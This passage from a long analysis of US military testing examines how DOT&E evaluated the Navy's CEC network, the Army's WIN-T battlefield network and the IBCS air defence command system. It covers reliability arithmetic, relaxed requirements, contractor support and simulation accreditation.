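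The size of the network was harder to imitate on shore. In September 2000, off the coast of Virginia, testers assembled more CEC units than ever before and found problems in how the network operated. Engineers then wrote software to reduce the effects in time for the next sea test in December. DOT&E did not record whether the laboratories had run a comparable network beforehand. But CEC had been part of the shore tests for over a year, and these problems emerged only when testers assembled a large group of real units.

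DOT&E considered the shore network helpful for development and for certifying software, but "not a substitute" for realistic operational testing. In the fiscal 2003 edition of *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, it wrote that such testing would, for the foreseeable future, need enough ships and aircraft of the right types to represent a real battle force. DOT&E had drawn a similar conclusion from the ACDS evaluation, which included accompanying ships, ordinary fleet operators and a realistic number of aircraft to track. It found that software for complex defence missions could not be adequately tested in any other setting.

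### The evaluation of 2001

The operational evaluation ran from late April to early May 2001, off Puerto Rico and Virginia. CEC linked four Aegis cruisers, two with an older version of the software and two with the newest. It also linked the carrier *John F. Kennedy*, the amphibious ship *Wasp*, two aircraft and, for the Virginia phase, two sites on land. Two destroyers without CEC also took part. Two of the cruisers, *Hue City* and *Vicksburg*, had sailed in the final developmental test a few weeks earlier.

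The *Kennedy* group and the two cruisers with older software spent 23 days at sea, 13 of them on the firing ranges. Crews fired real and simulated missiles at 42 targets, which imitated high-flying and sea-skimming cruise missiles. Some of the targets were actual cruise missiles.

DOT&E judged the shipboard CEC equipment effective and suitable. Ships with CEC tracked and engaged targets at greater ranges than they could without it, which gave them time for more salvoes. The equipment also exceeded its requirements for reliability and availability.

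In the same evaluation, DOT&E rated the battle group's integration and interoperability unsatisfactory. It attributed the lost benefit to the immaturity of the newest Aegis software, the cruisers' limited displays, and defects in ACDS Block 1. Three years after the failure at sea, two of the original four systems were still limiting the network's benefit.

Both verdicts can be correct. CEC did its own job and improved the ships' defences, but the assembled group fell short of what it should have been able to do. Because the Pentagon was deciding whether to buy CEC, the relevant verdict was the favourable one on the equipment. The Pentagon approved full production in April 2002 and told the Navy to pay for prompt solutions to the integration problems.

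The CEC program manager could not carry out many of those solutions because they required changes to other programs' combat systems. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002* predicted that the Navy probably would not demonstrate the corrections before early fiscal 2006. A year later, DOT&E saw no evidence that most of them would come soon, and its fiscal 2004 report said interoperability problems still kept operators from getting the full benefit of CEC.

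The Navy had found a better way to diagnose such faults in the 2000 and 2001 tests, when the executive in charge had teams from all four systems analyse the data together and report to a council of senior engineers, which recommended software changes. DOT&E suggested that other managers copy this arrangement. It made somebody responsible for the combined systems, but the slow progress afterwards suggests that joint analysis was not enough without control of each program's budget and schedule.

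### New versions, old problems

Each later version of a combat system or radar aircraft has needed a new check for compatibility, and the ships required for testing are not always available. The Navy postponed the evaluation of the aircraft version of CEC from fiscal 2002 to fiscal 2004 because the battle group it had planned to use deployed early. Meanwhile, it was losing the outer range in Puerto Rico, where it had done much of the earlier missile testing.

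When testers tried CEC on the new E-2D radar aircraft in 2012 and 2013, DOT&E found far more dual tracks than in the past. Errors between CEC and the aircraft's mission computer degraded the shared picture. The U.S. Navy (2015) requested extra money in its fiscal 2016 budget partly to deal with these dual tracks. The Army's air defence command system later had trouble with false and duplicate tracks too.

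The follow-on test on ships, with a new Aegis version called Baseline 9A, began in February 2015. According to DOT&E, shortages of test ranges and aerial targets delayed its completion until January 2016. DOT&E had already had to send Congress an early fielding report. The preliminary verdict was again that the system was effective and suitable. But under certain conditions, some messages did not reach every unit, so ships had inconsistent pictures, which could spoil the data they needed to aim their weapons. When a ship with an older version of Aegis helped with tracking, it also put unnecessary load on the network. DOT&E recommended that the Navy fix both problems and show in another follow-on test that the fixes worked.

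More testing did not always produce an answer. In 2019 the Navy ran another follow-on test of the E-2D version, but DOT&E judged it inadequate because the testers had departed from the approved plan.

The shipboard version now has variants for different combat systems, including those on *Gerald R. Ford*-class carriers, *Zumwalt*-class destroyers and recent Aegis ships. The Navy also plans a new generation of CEC hardware and software. DOT&E expects it to arrive in phases, so old and new versions may have to share a network for some years.

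## The Army's mobile battlefield network: WIN-T Increment 2

The ships on the CEC network exchanged data across open water, but an army brigade of several thousand soldiers has to do so around hills, trees and buildings while its command posts pack up and move. The US Army's network for this was the Warfighter Information Network – Tactical (WIN-T), which General Dynamics built. Increment 1 connected headquarters only when they were stationary. Increment 2 was supposed to keep commanders, down to company level, connected on the move. It met its performance requirements in a developmental test in 2011 but fell well short in an operational test in May 2012.

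### How the network follows a moving brigade

WIN-T carries voice, video and data over two kinds of radio link. The satellite link can reach any vehicle with a clear view of the satellite, but the vehicles share its capacity and an enemy may jam it. The line-of-sight radio sends signals along the ground from one vehicle to another, which takes load off the satellite and offers a second path if the satellite fails. DOT&E's *Warfighter Information Network* (2015) describes the main nodes:

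- The command-post truck has both links, and a 10-metre mast that soldiers raise when it is parked.
- The commander's vehicle, for the leaders of brigades and battalions, also has both links.
- The company vehicle, officially the Soldier Network Extension, has only the satellite link. It can also connect a company's short-range radios to the wider network.
- The relay tower, a 30-metre mast, passes line-of-sight signals between vehicles that cannot reach each other directly. Each brigade had one.

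As the vehicles move, a good link can weaken, or a ridge can block it. The routing software then has to find another path, through a third vehicle, the tower or the satellite.

The line-of-sight radios take turns on a shared channel. Each ten-millisecond period has 150 time slots for users' traffic, and a vehicle's data rate depends on how many slots it gets and how good its link is. With 50 slots, the best link carries about 12 megabits a second and the worst carries 0.9.

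### Seventy nodes in good conditions

Soldiers first tried Increment 2 in a limited user test in March 2009. DOT&E's *Warfighter Information Network* for that year listed poor reliability, slow routing and weak support for moving vehicles among the faults. The Army then ran developmental tests from December 2009 to July 2010, on a much smaller network. According to DOT&E, the contractor's engineers operated and maintained the equipment, simulated messages replaced real traffic, and the tests followed an engineering script. The network met its performance goals but not its reliability goals.

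The 2011 developmental test used a much larger network. The table compares it with the 2012 operational test, based on DOT&E's account after both tests.

| | Developmental test, 2011 | Operational test, May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | More than 70 nodes | A fully equipped brigade and a division headquarters |
| Setting | A proving ground in Maryland and the contractor's plant in Massachusetts | Desert, forest and urban terrain, with units in five states |
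| Conditions | Benign | Realistic missions, both stationary and on the move |
| Performance | Met requirements | Company vehicle, line-of-sight radio and relay tower not effective |
| Reliability | Missed requirements | Missed lowered requirements |

The two networks were probably of similar size, so the number of nodes probably does not explain the difference in performance. Defense One's *Here’s what they’re saying about WIN-T Inc 2’s just-completed IOT&E* (2012) reported that sixty vehicles in the operational test had on-the-move equipment. The operational test added distance, obstacles and soldiers with missions to carry out. It was also expensive, as part of one of the Army's twice-yearly network exercises, which cost an average of $158 million each and typically involved 3,800 soldiers and 1,000 vehicles, according to GAO's *Army Networks* (2013).

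The line-of-sight radio had passed an even easier test. In a government qualification test in 2012, engineers measured its data rate between two nodes, with nothing in the way and as many time slots as the link needed. The requirement was 27 megabits a second between parked command posts 12 kilometres apart, and 18 megabits a second to a moving vehicle 2 kilometres away. Even on the highest-quality link, the 27-megabit rate takes 110 slots and the 18-megabit rate takes 73. The engineers could not test both at once because that would take 183 slots, and only 150 are available.

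A brigade would need both at once, for many vehicles. In a later operational test, soldiers typically limited each command post to 50 slots so that others could use the channel. No link between command posts in that test reached even 12 megabits a second. DOT&E concluded that the radio could meet its requirement only under unrealistic conditions. Anyone could have predicted this without a field test by adding up the slots.

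### What failed in the field

Part of the 2012 test took place in the woods of Fort Campbell, Kentucky. Soldiers there lost the line-of-sight link at less than 2.5 kilometres, and mostly used it at less than one kilometre.

Open ground was better but still difficult at long range. A radio signal needs some clear space around the straight line between its antennas. Halfway along a path of length *d*, the radius of that space is about

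½√(*λd*),

where *λ* is the wavelength. At the radio's frequency of 4.9 gigahertz and a distance of 12 kilometres, this is about 13.5 metres. The command-post antennas stood 12.8 metres above the ground, and the curve of the Earth raises the ground between them by another two or three metres. So even a perfectly flat desert would partly block the signal at the required range.

The relay tower was meant to help with this, but one tower could not keep the line-of-sight network from splitting when the brigade spread out. The routing software also kept switching traffic back and forth between weak line-of-sight links and the satellite, a fault DOT&E called cycling. There had been a small hint of trouble in January, when the commander's vehicle lost up to 10% of its data capacity as it switched between links in a cold-weather test.

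The company vehicle had no line-of-sight radio that could have caused its problems. Its satellite link moved data too slowly for soldiers to use their command software or make successful phone calls while driving, although the link worked as a backup when the vehicle was parked. GAO added that the network's data capacity fell significantly at speeds above 25 miles an hour.

Testers also found that the network was not survivable. DOT&E detailed the network's security weaknesses in a classified annex, but wrote publicly that they would reduce a unit's ability to succeed in combat.

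Most of the other parts of the network were effective, including the satellite link, the command-post truck and the commander's vehicle. Soldiers told the testers they would still rather deploy with the system than without it. Army leaders did not dispute the test results, but justified fielding the equipment on the grounds that most deployed units had little more than voice radio at the time. This argument is reasonable, since a flawed network can be better than none, but it is weaker on security, because soldiers who depend on a network may be worse off when an enemy breaks into it.

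In September 2012 the Pentagon approved another 538 nodes, enough for nine brigades and three division headquarters. The program needed them to maintain production rates and keep to the Army's fielding schedule, according to the Department of Defense's *WIN-T Inc 2 December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013).

### Twice the planned mechanics

The 2012 test had twice as many field service representatives (contractor technicians who travel with a unit) as the Army's support plan called for. Even so, repairs to half the types of equipment took two to four times as long as the Army's 30-minute limit for the average repair. The average was 105 minutes for the commander's vehicle and 57 for the company vehicle.

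With the planned number of technicians, some vehicles would presumably have waited longer for repairs. The extra help may also have contributed to the favourable verdicts on effectiveness, because the soldiers were judging a network maintained by twice the normal staff. When the commander's vehicle had a problem, soldiers solved it without a technician only 43% of the time. By 2014 they did so 79% of the time, but only 67% of the time for the company vehicle, and DOT&E considered the Army still dependent on contractors for maintenance in combat.

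An evaluator who wants to know how a unit will manage alone has to limit the helpers to the planned number, or at least record every time they step in.

### Moving the pass mark

The reliability requirement that WIN-T missed in May 2012 was three months old. In February the Army had revised the mission profile, shortening the mission from 96 hours to 72 and changing the average time each type of node had to run between failures of an essential function. DOT&E described the change in required running time as a reduction of 30 to 60% at the time.

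The figures in its 2015 report are more varied. The requirement fell by 26% for the command-post truck and by 57% for the commander's vehicle, but rose from 300 hours to 529 for the company vehicle. The table shows the required and measured hours for the two moving vehicles in each test. All its 2014 measurements are for equipment on mine-resistant trucks, the type used in 2012.

| Average hours between failures | March 2009 | May 2012 | May 2013 | Oct–Nov 2014 |
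|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle, required | 900 | 385 | 182 | 144 |
| Commander's vehicle, measured | 87 | 167 | 112 | 377 |
| Company vehicle, required | 300 | 529 | 250 | 184 |
| Company vehicle, measured | 49 | 156 | 230 | 519 |

DOT&E reported in 2012 that the moving platforms had achieved less than a third of the requirement. The company vehicle was clearly below a third, at 29%. The commander's vehicle achieved 43% on the best estimate and was just below a third only on DOT&E's more cautious estimate of 128 hours.

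The Army lowered the requirements again before each of the next two tests, according to DOT&E's *Warfighter Information Network* for fiscal 2014. In 2013 it reduced the required chance of completing a mission without an essential failure from 90% to 80%, which doubled the permitted chance of failure and cut the required hours between essential failures by more than half. In 2014 it used data from the 2012 test to revise its assumptions about how much of each mission the equipment would be running. It assumed 45% for the commander's vehicle, but the actual figure in the 2014 test was 56%.

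Such changes can be justified. A mission profile is a forecast, and a program should correct it when soldiers use the equipment differently than expected. An unnecessarily strict requirement also wastes money. The Army considered the 90% standard "excessively high" compared with those for similar systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Warfighter Information Network-Tactical (WIN-T) Program*.

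The timing makes the case less convincing. All three changes followed disappointing results and came shortly before another operational test. GAO attributed the first to the system's poor reliability in the limited user test. DOT&E also warned that lower reliability means more spare parts, more maintenance and a larger supply burden, so relaxing the developer's requirements leaves more work for the units later.

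Changing a reliability requirement can change a test's verdict even if the equipment stays the same. In 2012 the company vehicle ran for 156 hours between failures, which was 52% of its original requirement, 29% of the requirement in force at the time and 85% of the one the Army adopted in 2014. A reader who saw only the verdicts from successive tests could not tell how much of any improvement was real.

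Much of the improvement in reliability was real. By 2014 the company-level equipment on a mine-resistant truck ran more than three times as long between failures as in 2012, and it would have passed under the 2013 requirement too. The last reduction in the requirements seems to have changed one reliability verdict, for the commander's equipment on the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle. DOT&E compared its cautious estimates with the requirements, and its estimate for this equipment was 167 hours, which passed the new requirement of 144 but would have failed the previous one of 182.

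The definition of a failure mattered at least as much. The official count left out vehicle failures, although soldiers had to leave engines idling to power and cool the network equipment, and the idling wore the vehicles out. By that count, the commander's equipment on a mine-resistant truck had a 90% chance of completing a 72-hour mission in 2014. When DOT&E included failures of the vehicle and other support equipment, the chance was 69%.

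### Repairs that moved the problem

To stop the cycling, the Army changed the routing software to send traffic over the satellite rather than a weak line-of-sight link. In the follow-on test of May 2013, the fault no longer affected missions. But DOT&E noted that the line-of-sight radio now carried only 30% of the brigade's traffic, down from 60% a year earlier. Part of the improvement therefore came from using the radio less.

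On 18 May the satellite network failed twice, for about an hour each time, because vehicles with poor satellite connections had drawn extra power and drained the supply that all the vehicles shared. The line-of-sight network should then have taken over, but three or four of the eight command posts lost contact with the rest of the brigade. The routing change had made the brigade more dependent on the satellite network, but it did not cause the break-up, since the line-of-sight network had already fragmented in 2012.

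The company vehicle also still had problems. All fifteen company commanders said it was distracting and that they would not take it to war. After a failure, the crew had to follow a long series of steps to restart it, and one mistake could make them start over. Frustrated soldiers often just switched off the power, which lengthened the restart and caused more failures. The Pentagon allowed the Army to buy another batch of equipment, but without company vehicles.

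The Army then simplified the controls, and in the second follow-on test, in October and November 2014, DOT&E found the company vehicle effective. The satellite outages did not recur either, but the brigade used on average only half as much satellite bandwidth as in 2013, and its peaks were smaller. A fix for overload needs to be tested under at least the original load, so the lack of outages is weaker evidence than it appears.

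Testers had no good way to test what would happen if the satellite failed again. Federal restrictions prevented them from jamming the signal to the satellite, and the Army had not found a realistic way to simulate losing it. The best evidence therefore came from the two accidental outages of 2013.

The line-of-sight radio, which the Army had not substantially changed, was still not effective. It carried 63% of the traffic between command posts, but nearly three quarters of that was between posts within a kilometre of each other. Halfway through the test, soldiers moved the relay tower to a spot where the terrain blocked its signal to the brigade's command post. They said the planning software gave inconsistent advice about where to put the tower. More towers, better software, or airborne relays, whose signals can pass over hills and trees, might have helped. The Army had planned airborne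 relays for Increment 3 but dropped them in May 2014.

Putting the equipment on Strykers created new problems:

- The satellite antenna stopped the machine gun from turning in a full circle.
- The network display was in front of the gunner, where the commander could not use it.
- The equipment drained the vehicle's batteries when the engine was off. One officer counted 28 replacement batteries on four Strykers.

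These are emergent failures. Neither a bench test of the network equipment nor a test of a Stryker without the antenna would have revealed a blocked gun.

In May 2015 the Director told Congress in DOT&E's *Operational Evaluation of Warfighter Information Tactical (WIN T) Inc 2* (2015) that the program had fixed nearly all the problems "that can be fixed". Although DOT&E still judged the network not survivable because of its cybersecurity, the Pentagon approved full production that month and ordered an independent security review. Fortune (2016) reported that the reviewers recommended better user training as well as changes to hardware and software.

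### The test that could not measure reliability

Without the airborne relays, Increment 3 consisted mainly of an improved satellite link and software for managing the network. In January and February 2016 the Army's test command checked the process it planned to use for collecting and analysing data in the coming operational test. The process failed, and the command was still trying to fix it when the test took place in May.

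The test gave DOT&E enough evidence to judge effectiveness and survivability. The satellite improvements were effective, but the management software was not, because database failures left soldiers with late and inaccurate information. The Army had withdrawn 7 of the 17 planned software features before the test because they were not ready.

DOT&E could not judge suitability. It blamed problems with the instruments and the collection of reliability data, as well as poor records of the contractor technicians' work. Suppose a node fails ten times in 1,000 hours, an average of 100 hours between failures. If a technician fixes four of the faults and nobody records them, the average appears to be 167 hours. A low number of recorded failures could therefore mean that the equipment is reliable, or that the technicians are good and the records are bad.

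The program quickly fixed the management software and demonstrated the fixes at the contractor's plant in July. DOT&E called this a good start but considered the tests too short and too easy to confirm that the fixes worked. The Army approved the improvements for deployment in September anyway.

### A good result, then a halt

In July 2017 a light infantry brigade tested smaller versions of the command-post truck and the network management centre at Fort Bliss, Texas. Five years after the system's initial operational test, DOT&E finally found it effective, suitable and survivable.

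The network resisted a realistic cyberattack in the test, but one expert contractor had configured its firewall and helped soldiers to run it. The test therefore gave little idea of how a brigade would do without such an expert. DOT&E wrote that the Army would need to pay for these experts or train its own soldiers to do the work. The Army's training also did not adequately prepare soldiers to install, operate and maintain the new truck.

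By then the Army was losing interest. In May its Chief of Staff, General Mark Milley, had told senators he was concerned that the Army's communications systems might not work in the kind of combat he expected. He described WIN-T as fragile and vulnerable, and reportedly said it could not operate on the move or in large, dense cities. In September the Army proposed to halt Increment 2 and two other programs, and to spend the $2.3 billion saved on a different approach. It had already equipped 14 brigades and 7 division headquarters, and planned to finish supplying its infantry and Stryker brigades and stop buying Increment 2 at the end of fiscal 2018.

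Milley's criticism and the favourable test result are compatible. The 2017 test, held at a desert base, covered lighter equipment for one kind of brigade, while Milley was worried about a future war against a stronger opponent. By the end of 2014 the Army had not run an operational test with a complete division, and it did not test the line-of-sight radio in forest again in 2013 or 2014.

For the last redesign of the moving vehicles' equipment, in 2018, DOT&E accepted a developmental test combined with observations of the first unit to receive it. DOT&E reported that the Army's testers found the equipment met its requirements and freed two crew seats in the Stryker. The Army later began fielding another network, the Integrated Tactical Network. C4ISRNET's *US Army's tactical network must overcome several challenges, says Pentagon weapons tester* (2022) reported that nobody had yet tested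 that network against an opponent contesting the radio spectrum.

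## The Army's air defence command system, 2015–2026

While its brigades were struggling with WIN-T, the US Army was also having Northrop Grumman develop an air defence network, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). It connects the Army's radars and launchers so that any radar can guide any weapon. In 2015 it destroyed its targets in two live firings. In 2016 soldiers tried to keep it running for three days at a time, and testers estimated that it had a 6% chance of doing so without a mission-stopping failure.

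### Any radar, any launcher

In the traditional arrangement, according to Breaking Defense's *Crunch Time For Army Missile Defense Network, IBCS*, a Patriot radar feeds a Patriot command post, which gives orders to a Patriot launcher. If a hill blocks the radar's view, the launchers have nothing to aim with, even if a different kind of radar nearby can see the target. IBCS replaces seven separate command systems with a single network, which has three main parts:

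- In the engagement operations centres, soldiers watch the air picture at computer workstations and order launches.
- Interface kits let existing radars and launchers exchange data with the network. For the Sentinel, an early-warning radar, the kit is a card that slides into the computer rack.
- Mobile relays carry the data to radars and launchers that are far from a centre.

The software combines the radar data into one picture and can pass a target to any connected launcher. The Sentinel radar did not originally provide data precise enough to aim a missile. Upgrading the Sentinels adds hundreds of radars to the network, but someone has to write and test new software for every type of equipment added.

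This flexibility also multiplies the combinations to test. Four types of radar and three types of launcher make twelve pairings, compared with three if each launcher has its own radar.

### Two firings and a warning

The firings of May and November 2015 took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to DOT&E, both were developmental tests in which Northrop Grumman contractors used the system to defeat missile targets. The tests showed that the network could carry data well enough to guide an interceptor, the central technical idea, but could not show whether soldiers could run the system or how long it would keep working.

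On 3 February 2016 the air defence command system's software had 32 open problem reports in the two most serious categories. The system averaged six to eight hours between aborts (failures that stop the whole system's mission), but the entry criterion for the coming limited user test was 31 hours. DOT&E warned that the system was immature and not ready for a production decision, but the Army went ahead.

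### Soldiers take over

The limited user test ran from March to May 2016 at White Sands and at Fort Bliss, Texas. It began with an endurance test, in which a crew operates a system continuously for the length of a real mission while testers record every failure. The soldiers had to complete three 72-hour periods. The limited user test also included two missile flight tests and a series of simulated raids, in which computers fed artificial targets to the real command equipment.

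The workstations slowed down and froze during missions. The median repair took about 13 minutes. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 195 kilometres in that time. DOT&E warned that such a delay could make the defenders lose several engagements and the places they were protecting.

For most of the endurance phase, the screens showed multiple false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to pick out the real target. Combining radars can clutter the display as well as extend coverage, as the Navy had found with CEC.

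The relays were also unreliable. A launcher that uses a distant radar needs every link between them to work. When a relay failed, the radar or launcher connected through it dropped off the network and operators could not use it.

IBCS could not work effectively over Link 16, the standard data link that US forces use to exchange tracks. It produced dual tracks, and there was confusion over which unit should report a given aircraft. The test was also the first attempt to connect IBCS to a Marine Corps air control centre. Connecting the two in a laboratory, as the Navy had done for its battle groups, might have revealed some of these problems before the soldiers arrived.

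Soldiers also could not coordinate properly with the authorities who identify aircraft and approve engagements. DOT&E called this a key function in air defence, and the shootdowns of 2003 show why. In surveys, 40% of operators complained of poor training, a category that included too little training time, weak lesson plans and inadequate documents. The technical manuals were incomplete.

The test covered only part of what the Army had planned to buy. The simulated raids were limited to basic air defence missions because the software was unstable and the operators had not learned the new functions. Testers therefore probably found fewer faults than they would have if the system had worked well enough for soldiers to try the rest.

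### The arithmetic of 72 hours

The Army required a 90% chance of operating for 72 hours without an abort. The constant-rate formula from the earlier radio example, P = e^(−*t*/*M*), converts this into a mean time between failures, *M*. It assumes that a system that has run for fifty hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started. Solving for *M* gives

*M* = −*t* / ln P.

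For a 90% chance of 72 hours, *M* is 72 / 0.105, or about 683 hours. For the 6% observed in the user test, it is 72 / 2.81, or about 26 hours.

| | Mean hours between aborts | Chance of 72 hours without an abort |
|---|---|---|
| Reported for 3 February 2016 | 6 to 8 | 0.01% at best |
| User test, March–May 2016 | about 26 (calculated) | 6% |
| Entry criterion for the user test | 31 | 10% |
| Requirement | about 683 (calculated) | 90% |

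A system that barely met the entry criterion would still have failed nine missions out of ten. Developers expect to repair faults as they go, so an entry criterion can reasonably be lower than the final requirement. But this one was lower by a factor of 22, and the system had not reached it a month before the test.

The six-to-eight-hour figure and the 6% come from different dates. Breaking Defense attributed both to a user test in February 2016, but the test did not start until March. The table also shows that the two figures cannot describe the same performance if the failure rate is constant. The system may have improved between those dates, or the testers may have counted differently. DOT&E did not explain the change.

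Three 72-hour periods total only 216 hours. If the 6% came from those hours alone, it would correspond to about eight aborts. The 95% confidence interval for the mean time between aborts would then run from about 14 to 63 hours, which implies a chance of completing a mission between 0.5% and 32%. The estimate is imprecise, but even the top of that range is far below 90%.

Showing that a system meets the requirement would take much longer. For 90% confidence that the mean is at least 683 hours, testers would need about 1,570 hours, or 22 periods in a row, without an abort.

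DOT&E also reported that the engagement operations centre ran for up to 16 hours on average before a failure made its operations ineffective. The minimum requirement was 446 hours. A centre could apparently fail more often than the whole system aborted, presumably because another centre could sometimes take over.

Software can break the assumption of a constant failure rate. Suppose a program fails to release memory it has finished using and always locks up after 30 hours. The formula would give it a 9% chance of lasting 72 hours, when the true chance is zero. If engineers restart it before each three-hour trial, they could run a hundred trials and never see the fault. DOT&E did not say why the IBCS workstations became sluggish, but faults that build up over time are a good reason to run an endurance test without restarting the equipment.

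### Demonstrations and tests

The limited user test also included successful missile intercepts. In a statement to Defense News, Northrop Grumman cited an April 2016 flight test in which soldiers destroyed ballistic and cruise missile targets. The company said such results "prove the IBCS objective, architecture and design are sound". An Army spokesman said "unanticipated results" were not uncommon outside a controlled environment. But DOT&E had warned the Army before the test that the system was immature, so the general result should not have been a surprise.

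Northrop Grumman's claim about the design may well have been right. A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once in conditions the organisers have chosen, whereas a test measures how well or how often the system does it across the conditions that matter, and can produce an unfavourable result. The April intercepts were good evidence that IBCS could guide missiles, but very weak evidence that it would still be working on the third day of a war.

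ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025) gave Northrop Grumman's count as 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015, a period that includes the spring of 2016. By July 2026, the count had reached 34 consecutive successes and 44 intercepts, according to a company press release, WebWire's *Tested and Trusted*.

The formula shows how both results are possible. If each flight test needs the system to run for two hours, thirty-four tests add up to 68 hours, which is less than one of the three periods in the endurance test. A system with a mean of 100 hours between aborts would have a 51% chance of getting through those 68 hours without an abort, and a 49% chance of completing a single 72-hour mission. The two-hour figure is invented, and the software changed a great deal over the decade, so this is not an estimate of how reliable IBCS is now. But a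 system can pass many short tests and still have a serious endurance problem, especially if the organisers can delay a launch until everything is working.

DOT&E applies the same distinction to other air defence equipment. Its *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* covers a new radar that will share data with IBCS, and reports four developmental flight tests in fiscal 2025. These tests demonstrated the radar's capability, but DOT&E did not use them to judge operational effectiveness because the setting was not operational. In its operational assessment, the radar had low reliability and took unacceptably long to set up and pack away, and DOT&E found it not suitable.

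### Rebuilding the software

In July 2016 the Army tried a new version of the IBCS software, and its laboratory and soldiers again found numerous deficiencies. In August it put the production decision planned for November on hold. DOT&E told the Army to fix all serious faults and run another operational assessment first. It also recommended that the Army develop and publish a mission profile and decide how reliable the system had to be when the first units received it. Planners normally settle both before designing a test.

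Rob Jassey, Northrop Grumman's manager for IBCS, told Breaking Defense that the user test was "the first time anyone had seen it all together". The company then completely rebuilt the user interface and began running the software for days at a time in its own facilities and a government laboratory. Jassey said that simulations and laboratory tests could only partly test a system this complex, so field tests with real soldiers were vital. The long runs were still an important change, because they let a developer look for endurance faults without taking a battalion into the field.

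The next trials with soldiers were larger. Shephard's *Northrop’s IBCS shows long-distance capability* described a five-week event that connected more than 20 nodes in New Mexico, Texas and Alabama. In developmental tests that began in April 2019, DOT&E found version 4.5 of the software more stable than version 3.1.1, which soldiers had used in 2016.

The Army then repeated the limited user test from July to September 2020. The Department of Defense said the two flight tests that August succeeded, and DOT&E reported preliminary signs that the system was more reliable and stable than in 2016. DOT&E put its full assessment in a classified report for the production decision that November. In December 2021, before the main phases of the initial operational test had begun, the government awarded a five-year contract for up to 160 systems for the Army and foreign partners.

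### An initial test in two parts

The Army had planned to start that test in September 2021 but, unlike in 2016, postponed it to January 2022. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air & Missile Defense (AIAMD)* for fiscal 2021 attributed the delay to deficiencies in some critical capabilities, which software testing had revealed.

Some of the faults remained in January, so the Army split the test in two. Between January and March, soldiers ran the system for sustained periods with real aircraft and simulated raids. Northrop Grumman told Defense News that the soldiers intercepted three targets in two flight tests, in some cases under electronic attack (*IBCS challenged in two flight tests during operational evaluation*, 2022). The testers also found more software deficiencies. Northrop Grumman and the Army modified the software, and the second phase, which included a third flight test, ran from August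 to October.

According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* for fiscal 2022, only data from the second phase would count in judging how well the system performed integrated air defence. This makes sense if the first version of the software will never be used in combat. But it also turned the first phase into something like a rehearsal, and a program that can keep fixing its system and repeating the test will eventually get a better result, partly by chance. DOT&E planned to use data from both phases to judge suitability, which gave it more hours of operation but mixed two versions of the software.

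DOT&E considered the test adequate and published its findings in a classified report in March 2023. A month later the program received approval for full-rate production, according to the fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. But the approval to issue the equipment was conditional and covered only one test battalion in the continental United States. DOT&E also told the Army to complete the corrections recommended in the classified report and demonstrate that they worked, so some deficiencies evidently remained.

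Outsiders cannot tell how serious the system's weaknesses were in the 2022 test. In 2016 the public could read that the system had a 6% chance of completing a mission, but DOT&E's public accounts of the 2022 test contain no comparable figure. There are legitimate reasons to hide an air defence network's weaknesses from an enemy. But because of this secrecy, the public evidence since then consists largely of successful intercepts, and intercepting targets was never the main problem.

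### What accreditation means

Large raids are the hardest part of air defence to stage in a live test, because every shot uses up a missile and a target, and a real attack might involve dozens of missiles from several directions. To test them, the Army connects real command centres to computers that simulate the radars, launchers, interceptors and enemy. After the Patriot shootdowns, DOT&E had asked for more simulators for a similar purpose.

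The results are only as good as the imitation, so the Army has to establish that a simulation is good enough. The process has three steps:

1. Verification: engineers check that the program does what its designers intended. If the design has a rocket motor burning for ten seconds, the simulated motor should burn for ten seconds.
2. Validation: they compare the simulation's predictions with measurements from real equipment.
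3. Accreditation: an official body reviews this evidence and accepts the simulation for a particular use. For IBCS, that body is the Army Test and Evaluation Command.

Accreditation is limited to a particular use because a simulation can be accurate in one situation and wrong in another. Suppose a simulated radar detects a single aircraft in clear weather at 80 kilometres, and the real radar does so at 78. That might justify using the simulation to train operators, but it would be little evidence of how well the simulation represents twenty missiles arriving together under jamming, where the real radar might lose half of them. Engineers also have to repeat the work when the equipment or the simulation changes. The test command re-accredited the IBCS simulation between the two phases of 2022.

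A poor simulation can make a good system fail or a bad one pass, and evaluators may be unable to tell which happened. In November 2023 IBCS took part in an Army test campaign built around the LTAMDS radar. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* for fiscal 2024 called the campaign inadequate for assessing effectiveness because the radar's simulation was immature and unaccredited. When DOT&E assessed the radar again in 2024, it judged the accreditation invalid for the test. It could draw conclusions about aircraft and cruise missiles, but not about the radar's effectiveness against tactical ballistic missiles.

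A more basic failure occurred the same year, in a trial of a new launcher designed to work with IBCS. Testers had planned a large set of simulated engagements, but the missile flight model was not accredited for this use and did not simulate a flight for most of the launch commands. DOT&E discarded the performance data from that phase and had to judge effectiveness from two live firings. The launcher and the IBCS operations centre also had frequent communications faults during the simulated missions, so connecting a new weapon to IBCS was still not routine.

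Each radar and launcher needs its own simulation, and the simulations have to work together as the real equipment does, so the Army has a second system of systems to build and check. DOT&E recommended better simulation tools for IBCS in every annual report from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2025.

### The follow-on test

The follow-on operational test was supposed to check the corrections and evaluate new capabilities. It also had to cover new equipment, because the first low-rate production units arrived in June 2024, after the initial test, with upgrades to much of the hardware. The Army intended to use the results to decide whether to issue IBCS across its Patriot battalions and send it to Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

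Faults in the simulations delayed the start until June 2025. The program improved the tools to get them accredited but could not fully resolve some of the problems. The Army therefore scheduled a repeat of the simulated raids for early 2026, and DOT&E postponed its judgement on effectiveness until then. It warned that the simulation problems could also limit what it could say about suitability and survivability.

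In the live part of the follow-on test, on 2 October 2025, soldiers used IBCS to destroy two manoeuvring cruise missiles, each with the first interceptor fired, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (2025). The Army called this the culmination of the test, although the simulated raids still had to be repeated. ASDNews reported that production hardware was already on its way to Europe and the Indo-Pacific by that month, so the Army had started to act on the decision before completing the test meant to inform it.

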